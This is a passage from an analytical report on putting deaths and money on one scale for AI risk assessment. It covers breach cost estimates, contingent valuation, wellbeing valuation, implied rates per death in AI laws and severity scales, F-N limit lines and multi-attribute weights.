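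Distress accounts for 80 cents of the $295.73. The researchers valued each doctor's visit at $133, each therapy session at $89 and each course of medication at $54, but few victims sought any of them. A victim who slept badly for months but never saw a doctor adds nothing to the distress figure. The method also counts no loss when strangers read someone's medical records but never use them for fraud, so it covers the misuse of private data but not the loss of privacy itself.

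The researchers then estimated the cost of three large breaches:

| Breach | Records exposed | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Company's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, 2009 | 130 million | $593 million | $179 billion | $107 million |
| Target, 2013 | 40 million | $306 million | $4.1 billion | $18.5 million |
| Equifax, 2017 | 147 million | $264 million | $1.7 billion | up to $700 million |

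The lower estimate comes from comparing the number of victims in the six months before the breach with the number in a six-month period starting two months after it. The upper estimate is based on the assumption that stolen records keep producing victims for years but lose a fifth of their usefulness each month.

The upper estimate for Heartland isn't credible. It implies 172 million victims from 130 million records, and a cost nearly twelve times that of all American identity theft in the costliest year surveyed. The estimate is too high because the method attributes every identity theft in the country to leaked records and counts no records leaked before 2008. Heartland's lower estimate is also doubtful. The breach fell between the 2008 and 2012 surveys, and the researchers filled that gap with a steadily rising line, which would show an increase after any date in that gap. The lower estimates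 for Target and Equifax are better, since both breaches happened close to a survey year, but something else may have caused part of the rise in victims.

### Asking people: the *Exxon Valdez* and the birds

Some harms produce few bills to add up. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. One estimate put the lost recreation at only about $4 million. But people who never plan to visit the Sound may still value keeping it unspoiled, which economists call passive-use or non-use value. *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, published in *Resources*, explains that economists generally give losses of this value the same standing as lost visits.

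The state of Alaska used contingent valuation, the direct questioning that some researchers also use to estimate the VSL. For *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), interviewers described the spill to a national sample of households, and a plan to prevent another like it with escort ships. They asked whether each household would vote for the plan if it meant paying a one-off tax, and varied the amount between households. The median household would pay about $31. Multiplied by some 91 million households, that comes to $2.8 billion, or 700 times the value of the lost recreation.

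With so much money at stake, the method drew criticism. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, the later published version of the survey, points out that much of it appeared in a conference volume sponsored by Exxon. Exxon's interest is a reason to check the criticism carefully, but some of it was strong.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Desvousges and colleagues ran in the early 1990s and republished as *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (2010). They asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Surveys about risks of death show the same scope insensitivity, which is especially damaging for a loss curve. A hundredfold difference in harm should cover six centimetres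 of the developer's logarithmic axis, but based on these answers, all three losses would fall at almost the same point.

The American government asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. In 1993 the panel concluded that such surveys could give courts a reliable starting point for assessing damages, passive-use losses included, if researchers followed strict rules:

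- Interview people in person, and ask for a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost instead of letting them name a sum.
- Ask for willingness to pay, not willingness to accept, and choose the more cautious option wherever the design is in doubt.
- Remind people of their other expenses and of similar places that remain undamaged.
- Check that people understood and believed the scenario, and let them decline to vote.
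- Show that the answers respond adequately to the size of the harm.

Defenders of contingent valuation replied that the bird experiment fell well short of these standards. The researchers had recruited people in shopping malls and let them name any sum. The questionnaires also described the birds lost as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so the three losses may have seemed equally small. Defenders added that people usually offer more for larger benefits when the survey is well designed.

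This reply rebuts the charge that the method's answers are meaningless, but it doesn't make them accurate enough for a curve, because offering more for a larger benefit is much easier than offering the right amount more. If people offered 20% more to prevent a hundred times the harm, a large enough survey would detect the difference, but the resulting prices would still be badly wrong. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) allows surveys of this kind only where robust evidence from behaviour is missing. They are most useful for a specific loss that a specific plan would prevent, such as an oil spill, while a gradual loss of trust in online news is much harder to put to a vote.

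### Valuing changes in life satisfaction

Wellbeing valuation puts a value on a harm without asking anyone to name a price. Analysts compare the life satisfaction, rated from 0 to 10, of people who suffered the harm with that of similar people who didn't, and multiply the difference by a standard value. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets that value, in 2019 prices, at £13,000 for one point of satisfaction for one person for one year, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The guidance remains in force. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update it, the Chancellor pointed to the 2021 document and announced no new one.

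The method can price distress that never leads to a medical bill. If identity theft lowered the average victim's satisfaction by 0.1 points for one month, the loss would be £108, or about $140, compared with the 80 cents in the American estimate. For 23.9 million victims, that would add about $3.4 billion to the $7.1 billion total.

It also covers harm from job loss that lost wages don't capture, since unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people in work, even after analysts allow for their lower incomes. If an AI system put 10,000 people out of work for a year, and each lost half a point of life satisfaction beyond the effect of lower income, the extra loss would be £65 million.

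A British water company compared this method with a survey asking customers what they would pay. Sewage flooding inside a home came to £145,220 per property when valued through life satisfaction and £101,500 in the survey. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. HM Treasury suggests that the figures differ because the higher ones come from real floods and the lower ones from imagined reductions in risk. The rough agreement is encouraging, but it depends on more than the standard value of £13,000 per point per year. Indoor flooding lowered satisfaction by 0.508 points for six months, which is worth only about £3,300 per person at that rate, so most of the £145,220 comes from further steps that turn the measured effect into a value per property.

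Small effects on large populations are the main difficulty. If AI-generated fraud and fakery lowered the satisfaction of 60 million people by 0.1 points for a year, the loss would be £78 billion, as much as about 32,000 deaths at the British price. HM Treasury has less confidence in estimates of such marginal changes, and when a harm reaches everyone at once, analysts have no unaffected group for comparison. People also can't feel worse about surveillance they don't know about. For harms of this kind, even if the £13,000 figure is precise, the estimated change in satisfaction it is multiplied by may be little better than a guess.

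### Harms with no defensible price

Suppose misuse of an AI system helped a faction rig an election and permanently end democratic government in a country. Adding up costs would include the investigations and perhaps some lost economic growth, but not the loss of the right to vote out a government. Survey respondents would have to price something they have never experienced, and their answers would have the same problems of scale as those in the bird experiment. Life satisfaction might recover as people got used to the new regime, or appear to recover because they were afraid to answer honestly. None of these methods would give a good reason to prefer its estimate to one a hundred times larger.

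Severity scales don't give these harms a price either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put global democratic collapse in the same top category as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but caution that these may not be equivalent. Some philosophers argue that certain values can't have a price.

The analyst should then leave the price blank rather than set it at zero. A price of zero would imply that a safeguard that prevented only this harm was worth nothing. If the price is left blank, the total of the priced losses is a minimum estimate of the full loss. But software that adds up losses treats an empty cell as zero, so the curve looks the same either way unless the analyst marks the gap.

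One way to show an unpriced harm is to draw two lines. Suppose we add a fifth scenario to the developer's list, with a 0.2% yearly chance of permanently ending democracy in some country and $200 million in measurable costs. The lower line includes only the $200 million, while the upper line is drawn as if the loss were larger than any amount on the axis.

| Yearly loss on the societal curve | Probability, lower line | Probability, upper line |
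|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| $100 billion or more | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If the probabilities are right, the true curve lies between the two lines, whatever price a reader puts on democracy. The lines differ little at $1 billion, but at $100 billion the upper line's probability is three times the lower line's. The average loss has no such upper limit, so the developer should report it as "at least" the amount from the lower line.

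Decision-makers can still choose when the price of a harm is left blank. The UK government recommends calculating a switching value, which is how much an unpriced effect would have to be worth to change the choice. If a safeguard costing $50 million a year halved the 0.2% risk of losing democracy, it would be worth buying as long as that loss was at least as bad as losing $50 billion. In a country of 50 million people, that is $1,000 per person. Many people could agree that democracy is worth more than that, even if they could never agree on a price for it.

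Drawing two lines works only for a few harms. Every data breach involves some unpriced loss of privacy, and treating that loss as possibly unlimited would lift the upper line above 20% across the whole chart. The developer should use the upper line only for harms that could plausibly exceed everything priced in their scenario, and list smaller unpriced harms beside the curve with the number of people affected.

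## Who already puts deaths and money on one scale, and at what exchange rates?

Putting deaths and money on one scale requires an exchange rate, the amount of money treated as equal to one death. Governments that use a value of a statistical life (VSL) publish theirs. Other bodies publish a number of deaths next to a sum of money, and dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied rate. For AI, these implied rates range from $100,000 to $20 million per death, and most were probably never meant as prices.

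### Switzerland's national risk analysis

The Swiss government measures very different disasters in francs to compare them. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* (2026) is the fourth edition of its national risk analysis, published with 44 hazard files. The office says around 270 experts took part. For each hazard, experts estimated how much damage a scenario of "major" intensity would do and how likely it is, either in a survey or by the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own.

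In the method report for the previous edition, the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2020*, each damage indicator has its own scale. The final step uses marginal costs (the price of one more unit of damage) to convert the damage into money and add it up. In the developer's hospital shutdown, deaths would be one indicator and economic losses another. Because the conversion comes last, someone who rejects the price of a death can substitute another without asking the experts to redo their estimates.

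The office plots each scenario's total damage, in billions of francs, against its likelihood. The chart resembles a loss exceedance curve, but each point shows the likelihood of one scenario rather than of any loss at least that large. An analyst could use Kaplan and Garrick's method to turn the scenarios into a loss exceedance curve, but the result would be rough, because a flood or an epidemic can be milder or more severe than the scenario chosen to represent it.

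Deliberate attacks can't go on such a curve. In the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* method report, experts rate events with malicious intent by plausibility instead of likelihood. These events go on a separate chart that plots a plausibility index against damage in francs. The index can rank attacks, but its scores can't be added up to get the probability of losing a billion francs in a year. Most of the AI developer's scenarios involve misuse, so they would belong on the plausibility chart.

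In another document, the Federal Office for Civil Protection gives large disasters extra weight. It converts average yearly damage into francs using what people would pay to prevent it, then multiplies the result by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100, depending on which of five classes the event belongs to. The office lists the figures with and without this weighting, and describes the weighted ones as the real basis for planning disaster relief.

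A factor of 100 is very strong catastrophe aversion. If the developer's mass-casualty scenario fell in the top class, its average yearly loss at the American price per death would rise from $1.9 billion to about $190 billion. For 100,000 deaths, raising the death toll to the power of 1.4 would give the same increase. The Swiss factor applies to all the damage in the event, so a destroyed building also counts for 100 times as much.

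The steps between classes are also a problem, because an event that barely enters a higher class counts about three times as much as one that just misses it. A precaution that reduced the damage very slightly could therefore appear to remove two-thirds of the risk. The office publishes the unweighted figures alongside the weighted ones, so readers can at least see how much of a ranking comes from the weights.

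### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Two AI laws that Anterola and colleagues summarise, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set one limit at 50 deaths or serious injuries and another at $1 billion in damage. Neither law states a price per death, but dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per death or serious injury, somewhat above the American value of a statistical life of $14.2 million.

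This arithmetic doesn't give a single rate per death, because serious injuries also count. American transport officials value a serious injury at 0.105 of a death. If all 50 casualties were serious injuries, the harm would equal about 5 deaths, and the implied rate would be $190 million per death.

The division also assumes that 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are equally bad, which the word "or" doesn't establish. A legislature can decide that each is enough to justify special rules without comparing them. Similarly, an airline can charge extra for any bag over 23 kilograms or 158 centimetres, because heavy bags and large bags are each a nuisance, without deciding that a kilogram is worth seven centimetres.

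Suppose an attack kills 40 people and causes $900 million in damage. At an exchange rate of $20 million per death, the total harm would be $1.7 billion, well over the limit. But the attack doesn't qualify under either law, because both laws test deaths and damage separately and it falls short on each test.

The two laws treat the harms alike only in that either harm brings a risk under the same rules. But that is a decision about which risks to regulate, not about how bad they are, so $20 million per casualty should not be used as the legislatures' valuation of a life. A fine that rose by $20 million with each death would be much better evidence of such a valuation.

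### Company thresholds without numbers

Many AI companies avoid comparing deaths with money by defining danger in terms of what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the capability thresholds for cyberattacks at seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. None of these thresholds specifies a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Google's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The only sum of money in the table is the $1 million that an attacker might spend on computing, which appears in Magic's threshold.

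These thresholds imply no exchange rate between deaths and money, so a company using them needs another way to judge whether a cyberattack that kills 30 people is worse than one that costs $1 billion.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also don't put different harms on a common scale. They count harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy and social norms as possible grounds for calling a risk intolerable, and they advise developers to estimate the severity of each. But they don't recommend a standard severity scale, and they want a range of people from outside the companies to help set the thresholds. Involving outsiders may be a fairer way to choose an exchange rate, though a rate would still have to be chosen.

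### A million deaths or $100 billion

Severity scales imply an exchange rate between deaths and money because each level lists several kinds of harm side by side. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to divide 100 percentage points among five severity levels for 24 risks from AI. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss, which implies $100,000 per death, less than one-hundredth of the American value of a statistical life (VSL).

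The rate varies within the scale. The level below, "severe", starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which gives $1 million per death. It ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which gives $10,000 per death. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

The top level of the original scale started at $10 billion. During a trial of the survey, the researchers learned that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion. Because they left the number of deaths unchanged, the implied price of a death rose tenfold for reasons unrelated to the value of life.

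Saeri and colleagues are cautious about equivalence, so it would be unfair to say they price a life at $100,000. But the mismatch still affects how to read their results. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions. Because a loss of $100 billion with no deaths would count as catastrophic, just as a million deaths would, these figures can't be read as the chance of a million deaths.

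A loss of that size can build up gradually, without a dramatic event. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, a 4% increase caused by AI would add $100 billion over five years. Whether an expert counted such a loss as one outcome would depend on how they read the question.

The ambiguity makes the survey hard to use for a loss exceedance curve. A 10% chance over five years, spread evenly, is about 2.1% a year, which gives the height of a point. But the point's horizontal position could be $100 billion, or $14.2 trillion if the expert was thinking of a million deaths and the analyst used the American price per death. Those positions are 6.5 centimetres apart on the developer's chart.

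The same scale would also misplace the developer's own scenarios. In the mass-casualty misuse scenario, the 100,000 deaths are only "severe", but the $500 billion of economic harm raises the event to "catastrophic". In the hospital shutdown, the 30 deaths are "substantial", one level below "severe", but the $2 billion cost raises the event to "severe".

### A scale built on $10 million per death

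*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) includes a severity scale intended to equate different kinds of harm. The paper adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors give each scenario one of six severity levels and a likelihood, and a table combines the two into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Wisakanto and colleagues define their levels first in deaths. They multiply successive Fibonacci numbers, starting from 21 (21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55 and so on), and round the results to get boundaries of about 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. They then translate these into "isolevels" for other harms, including "dollar-equivalent damages".

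At four of the six levels, the rate is exactly $10 million per death. Level 4 pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death. The $40 billion is almost certainly a misprint for $400 billion. The death toll follows from the formula, so the error must be in the dollar amount. With $400 billion, the dollar amounts for the first five levels rise by factors of about 20, 35, 57 and 88, close to the Fibonacci numbers 21, 34, 55 and 89, whereas $40 billion would make the last two factors 6 and 875.

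Another row of the table has a similar error. Level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year or more, but level 5 starts at only 15,000. At the lower levels, one death counts the same as about 300 people out of work, or roughly $33,000 per person out of work if a death is valued at $10 million. On that basis, level 5 should start at about a billion people.

The error in the dollar row could change an assessment, though an assessor who looked only at deaths wouldn't notice it. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be at level 4 on the printed scale but at level 3 with the probable correction.

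The top level starts at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion, which is $800,000 per death rather than $10 million. At $10 million per death, the threshold would have been $5,000 trillion, more than 40 years of world output. Wisakanto and colleagues don't explain the lower rate, but they may have wanted to keep the threshold within what the world could actually lose.

If so, the limit is unnecessary, since a dollar *equivalent* for deaths can exceed the world's wealth, as the developer's figure for extinction does. The limit also makes the scale inconsistent. At $10 million each, 40 million deaths equal $400 trillion, yet the scale puts them at level 5 and a purely financial loss of $400 trillion at level 6.

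The table shows the rates that result from dividing the money by the deaths at the start of each level or test.

| Source | Deaths | Money | Implied rate per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million per casualty |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1; 20; 700; 3.5 million | $10 million; $200 million; $7 billion; $35 trillion | $10 million |
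| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant to be $400 billion) | $1 million ($10 million if corrected) |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Even where the starting points match, two events at the same level may differ greatly in severity. Level 4 of the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues runs from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths, and its examples include both the Iraq War and Brexit. Such a scale is useful for sorting a long list of scenarios quickly, but a loss exceedance curve requires an estimate of each scenario's loss.

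### Why the rates differ by a factor of 200

The highest rate in the table is 200 times the lowest, a spread large enough to change decisions, although the official American and British prices per death differ by a factor of only 4.5. At $20 million per death, the developer's mass-casualty scenario, with 100,000 deaths, comes to about $2.5 trillion, or $2.5 billion a year on average. At $100,000 per death, it comes to $515 billion, or $515 million a year, and the deaths make up only 2% of the total. A safeguard that removed the scenario for $1 billion a year would be worth buying at any rate above about $5 million per death.

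This is weak evidence of disagreement about the value of life, because the AI figures, unlike official prices, are mostly round numbers that mark where concern should begin. "1 million deaths or $100 billion" implies $100,000 per death, but nobody who wrote it had to decide whether to spend $200,000 to save a life. The $10 million used by Wisakanto and colleagues is the only rate in the table that looks deliberate, and the only one between the British and American official prices.

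The monetary value per death also tends to fall as disasters get larger. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the threshold for "catastrophic" is 10,000 times the threshold for "severe" in deaths, but only 1,000 times in money. This is equivalent to a monetary loss that grows as the death toll to the power of 0.75. The Swiss weights instead increase with the size of the disaster, and can make each death in the largest disasters count 100 times as much.

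The two columns most likely don't match because people who write such scales choose amounts of money that sound plausible as financial losses. A loss of $100 billion already sounds catastrophic, and few people would think of writing $14 trillion, which is roughly what a million deaths come to at the American price. Anyone who wants the columns to be equal should choose a price per death first and calculate the money from it. If the columns aren't meant to be equal, the scale should include a note saying so, because users will otherwise treat them as interchangeable.

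A developer drawing its own curve should take its price per death from VSL research, not from these pairs. The legal thresholds still matter for working out which scenarios a law covers, but the developer should check each scenario against the two thresholds separately, because adding the harms together first would give the wrong answer.

### Staying in dollars

Some researchers who calculate risks from AI measure only one kind of harm, so they don't need an exchange rate. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does in US dollars. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and a computer combines them by repeatedly drawing values at random. The result is supposed to be the probability that annual damage exceeds a given number of dollars.

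The random draws represent the experts' uncertainty about each quantity, not how losses vary from year to year, so this result isn't a point on a loss exceedance curve, though it looks like one. Suppose the experts were certain that mass-casualty misuse had a 0.1% yearly probability and would cause $505 billion in economic loss. Every draw would then give the average, $505 million a year, and the probability of losing more than $1 billion would appear to be zero, while on a true loss exceedance curve it would be 0.1%.

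The difference is small for phishing and other frequent crimes, because the total in most years is close to the average. It is very large for rare disasters, which are also the events most likely to kill many people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk when losses are fat-tailed, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Until someone does that, their results are better described as a range for the *average* annual damage. They use this form in one example, a claim of 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

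Carpenter and colleagues would measure a much wider range of disasters in money. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and financial loss for each. Underwriters' experience with rare events would help them estimate the probabilities. But they usually measure losses by what insurers pay out, so the exchange rate for a death would depend on the policy, as it did in the Atlanta bomb exercise. They would need separate instructions to price deaths independently of insurance payouts.

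### Dollars for cyberattacks, casualties for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues use two units of harm. They measure harm from cyberattacks in dollars, so they can compare their estimate with a dollar limit. They estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses if the public had ordinary access to it. To bring the added losses below $1 billion a year, Anthropic would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with ordinary public access.

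Those figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, and the comparison with $1 billion is loose. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which cause damage through many small crimes, while SB 53's test requires a single incident. Anterola and colleagues therefore use $1 billion only as a rough reference point and don't claim that any one attack would reach it.

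For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues switch to casualties and compare them with the other half of the law's test, more than 50 deaths. They note that a VSL could convert the deaths into dollars, but they prefer to avoid "a contestable conversion parameter". This is reasonable if the only question is whether a model exceeds a limit for biological harm, because a regulator can enforce that limit without first settling whether a death is worth $3 million or $14 million. The choice is largely untested so far, since they give no figures for the number of biological attacks or the casualties from each.

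A company that counts deaths and dollars separately still needs an exchange rate when it has to choose between precautions. Suppose a developer's model is expected to cause $500 million in cyber damage and 25 deaths from biological attacks each year, and the developer can afford to eliminate only one of these harms. Each is half of its legal threshold, so comparing them as shares of their thresholds makes them equal, which implies a value of $20 million per death. At the American VSL, the 25 deaths come to $355 million, so the developer should eliminate the cyber damage. If it values each death at more than $20 million, it should eliminate the deaths instead.

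## What can be used instead of a single monetary axis?

An analyst can draw one curve for deaths and another for monetary losses. This doesn't require putting a monetary value on deaths, although someone may need to do so later to make decisions using the curves.

### A separate curve for deaths

An F-N curve shows deaths instead of money, so it leaves out the developer's data breach, which kills nobody. Adding up the remaining scenarios from the worst gives a 0.001% yearly chance of extinction, a 0.1% chance of 100,000 or more deaths, and a 2.1% chance of 30 or more. The vertical axis strictly shows the average number of such events per year, but for rare events this is almost the same as the probability. Extinction and the mass-casualty event share a position on the company curve, but here they are separated by a factor of 80,000 in deaths, without anyone having to put a price on a life.

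The idea came from nuclear safety. Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* recounts that in 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed judging every possible reactor accident by its frequency and size. Farmer measured size by the amount of radioactive iodine released, and drew a line on logarithmic axes that accidents should stay below. A release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. But the same release kills more people near a city than on an empty coast, so Farmer's line didn't limit deaths directly.

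The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 plotted deaths and property damage on separate charts. For deaths, it compared 100 reactors with air crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and meteorites. A few years later G. H. Kinchin, of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, proposed limits on deaths. He thought the total risk from the country's reactors should be roughly comparable to the risk from meteorites. He drew one line for immediate deaths and another for deaths from cancer years later, which he allowed to happen 30 times as often. So even with only deaths on the axis, he had to decide how one kind of death compares with another.

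### Limit lines

Regulators who use F-N curves often draw a line that the curve should not cross. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual formula:

yearly frequency of N or more deaths ≤ C ÷ N^α

The constant C sets the height of the line, and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. If α is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, a strong form of catastrophe aversion that most surveys of the public don't support.

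The British limit began as a single point. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy statement by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took this limit from the case of Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial sites on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to the people living there, and ministers judged it just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. The limit therefore rests on one political decision about one place. Later guidance for HSE's inspectors extended the point into a line with an α of 1, which makes C equal to 0.01. For industrial sites, the Netherlands used a C of 0.001 and an α of 2.

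| Deaths in one event | Developer's yearly probability | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 2.1% (1 in 48) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 8 billion | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 sextillion |

The developer fails the British test even at the original point. Its chance of killing 50 or more people in one event is 0.1% a year, five times the limit of 0.02%. On the extended line, its risk is about 60 times the limit at 30 deaths, 10,000 times at 100,000 deaths and 8 million times at extinction.

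The first of these comparisons means more than the last. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam. And nobody could show that a risk of extinction is below 1 in 800 billion. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a 1975 proposal by Bowen that avoids this problem. Bowen would have kept the same limit for very large accidents but required more confidence, such as 99%, that the plant met it. He argued that after a disaster, people can't easily tell bad luck from an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk. That worry applies at least as strongly to AI, where the analysis is based on far less experience.

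### Why limit lines give inconsistent answers

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) makes two objections to limit lines. One is that whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it by the most. Suppose one plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people once in 9,000 years. The British line allows 100 deaths once in 10,000 years, so the plant fails, with an average of 0.011 deaths a year. A second plant has accidents of every size up to 100,000 deaths, each exactly as often as the line permits. It passes, with an average of 0.12 deaths a year, eleven times as many.

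The other objection is that the verdict can depend on how an analyst groups the risks. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with a limit of 1 ÷ N accidents a year that kill N or more people. One system kills 10 people every 10 years, and another kills 100 people every 100 years, so each exactly meets the limit. The pair should then exactly meet a doubled limit of 2 ÷ N. But the pair has 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, which is only 55% of the doubled limit of 0.2.

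Two systems that are each unacceptable can therefore pass when they are assessed together. If both kinds of accident were 50% more frequent, each system would fail by itself, but the pair would use only about 83% of its joint allowance. A chemicals regulator can guard against this by requiring a separate test for every site. AI development has no such natural unit, so a developer could draw one curve per model, per product or for the whole company, and would have a reason to choose whichever grouping passed.

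Evans and Verlander would minimise average harm instead. Averages can be added together, so grouping makes no difference. HSE moved part of the way towards this view in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn. There, HSE preferred the expected number of deaths because research had questioned weighting large accidents more heavily. For the AI developer, though, extinction accounts for 80,000 of about 80,100 expected deaths a year, so it dominates this average as it does the monetary one.

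Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local Dutch officials, reports that an evaluation found the F-N curve a poor match for how administrators and citizens think about risk. The new Dutch planning law replaces the curve with mapped zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still consider the chance of ten or more deaths, but they no longer use the curve to judge it. Mapped zones help when a hazard has a fixed location, which misuse of an AI system usually doesn't have.

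### What two curves hide

Drawing deaths and money on separate curves also hides whether they come from the same event. Suppose one developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people and does $505 billion of economic harm. A second developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people and does no other harm, and a separate 0.1% yearly chance of an event that does $505 billion of economic harm and kills nobody. The two developers have the same F-N curve and the same monetary curve.

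Yet the second developer is twice as likely to have a disaster of some kind, though any such disaster would be less severe than the first developer's. A safeguard that blocked one scenario would remove all of the first developer's risk but only part of the second's. A regulator needs the list of scenarios to tell the two developers apart. A chart can show this list with deaths on one axis, money on the other, and a dot for each scenario labelled with its probability.

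### Scores and swing weights

Multi-attribute utility combines the two kinds of harm into a score. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. In its simplest form, with higher scores meaning more harm, it is

score = w₁ × d + w₂ × m

Here *d* runs from 0 for no deaths to 1 for the most deaths under consideration, *m* does the same for money, and the two weights add up to 1.

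This formula is right only for someone who doesn't care whether the two harms coincide. For example, one coin toss might lead to either both 100,000 deaths and a $1 trillion loss or no harm at all, and another to either the deaths alone or the loss alone. Each harm has a 50% chance in both gambles, so the formula gives both an average score of 0.5. For someone who agrees with that, it doesn't matter that two separate curves don't show whether the harms coincide. Many people wouldn't agree. They might prefer the second gamble because the economy would be intact to care for survivors if the deaths occurred.

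Keeney and Raiffa allow for this with a third term, *k* × *d* × *m*, which counts only when both harms occur. With weights of 0.7 for deaths, 0.1 for money and 0.2 for the combination, the first gamble still averages 0.5 but the second averages 0.4.

Analysts often find the weights by asking about swings, or changes from the worst outcome to zero harm. For example, a regulator would imagine facing both 100,000 deaths and a $1 trillion loss, and say which they would rather reduce to zero. If they choose the deaths, that swing gets 100 points, and they rate the other swing relative to it. A rating of 25 points gives weights of 0.8 for deaths and 0.2 for money.

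If *d* and *m* both rise linearly, each death adds 0.8 ÷ 100,000 to the score, or 0.000008. Each million dollars adds 0.2 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0000002. The weights therefore count one death as much as $40 million, even though the regulator never named a price.

| Weight on 100,000 deaths | Weight on $1 trillion | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.76 | $3.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $10 million |
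| 0.59 | 0.41 | $14.4 million |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | $40 million |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | $190 million |

The first row is close to the British price and the third to the American one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the developer's hospital shutdown scores 0.00065 and the mass-casualty event 0.901. A straight-line score is a monetary curve in different units, so multiplying these scores by $5 trillion gives $3.25 billion and $4.5 trillion, the same losses the societal curve would show with deaths priced at $40 million each.

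The weights also can't be interpreted without the ranges they refer to. If the analyst extends the scale for deaths to 8 billion to include extinction but leaves the weights at 0.8 and 0.2, the implied price of a death falls from $40 million to $500. "Lives get 80% of the weight" sounds equally protective in both cases, so anyone who publishes such weights should publish the implied price beside them.

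The method is useful because its curved scales let the price of a death change with the size of the disaster, and because a panel can rate a harm with no natural unit, such as damage to democracy, from 0 to 100. People also judge the large outcomes in dispute, which they don't do in VSL research. But someone who objects to pricing lives has no reason to find the method more acceptable than a price.

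### Deciding without a full exchange rate

Some choices need less than an exact price. Suppose another developer, whose products cause an average of 100 deaths and $600 million of economic harm a year, can afford only one of four equally expensive safeguards:

| Safeguard | Deaths prevented per year | Economic harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| User screening | 50 | $300 million |
| Activity logs | 40 | $200 million |
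| Biology filter | 80 | $50 million |
| Hacking filter | 5 | $500 million |

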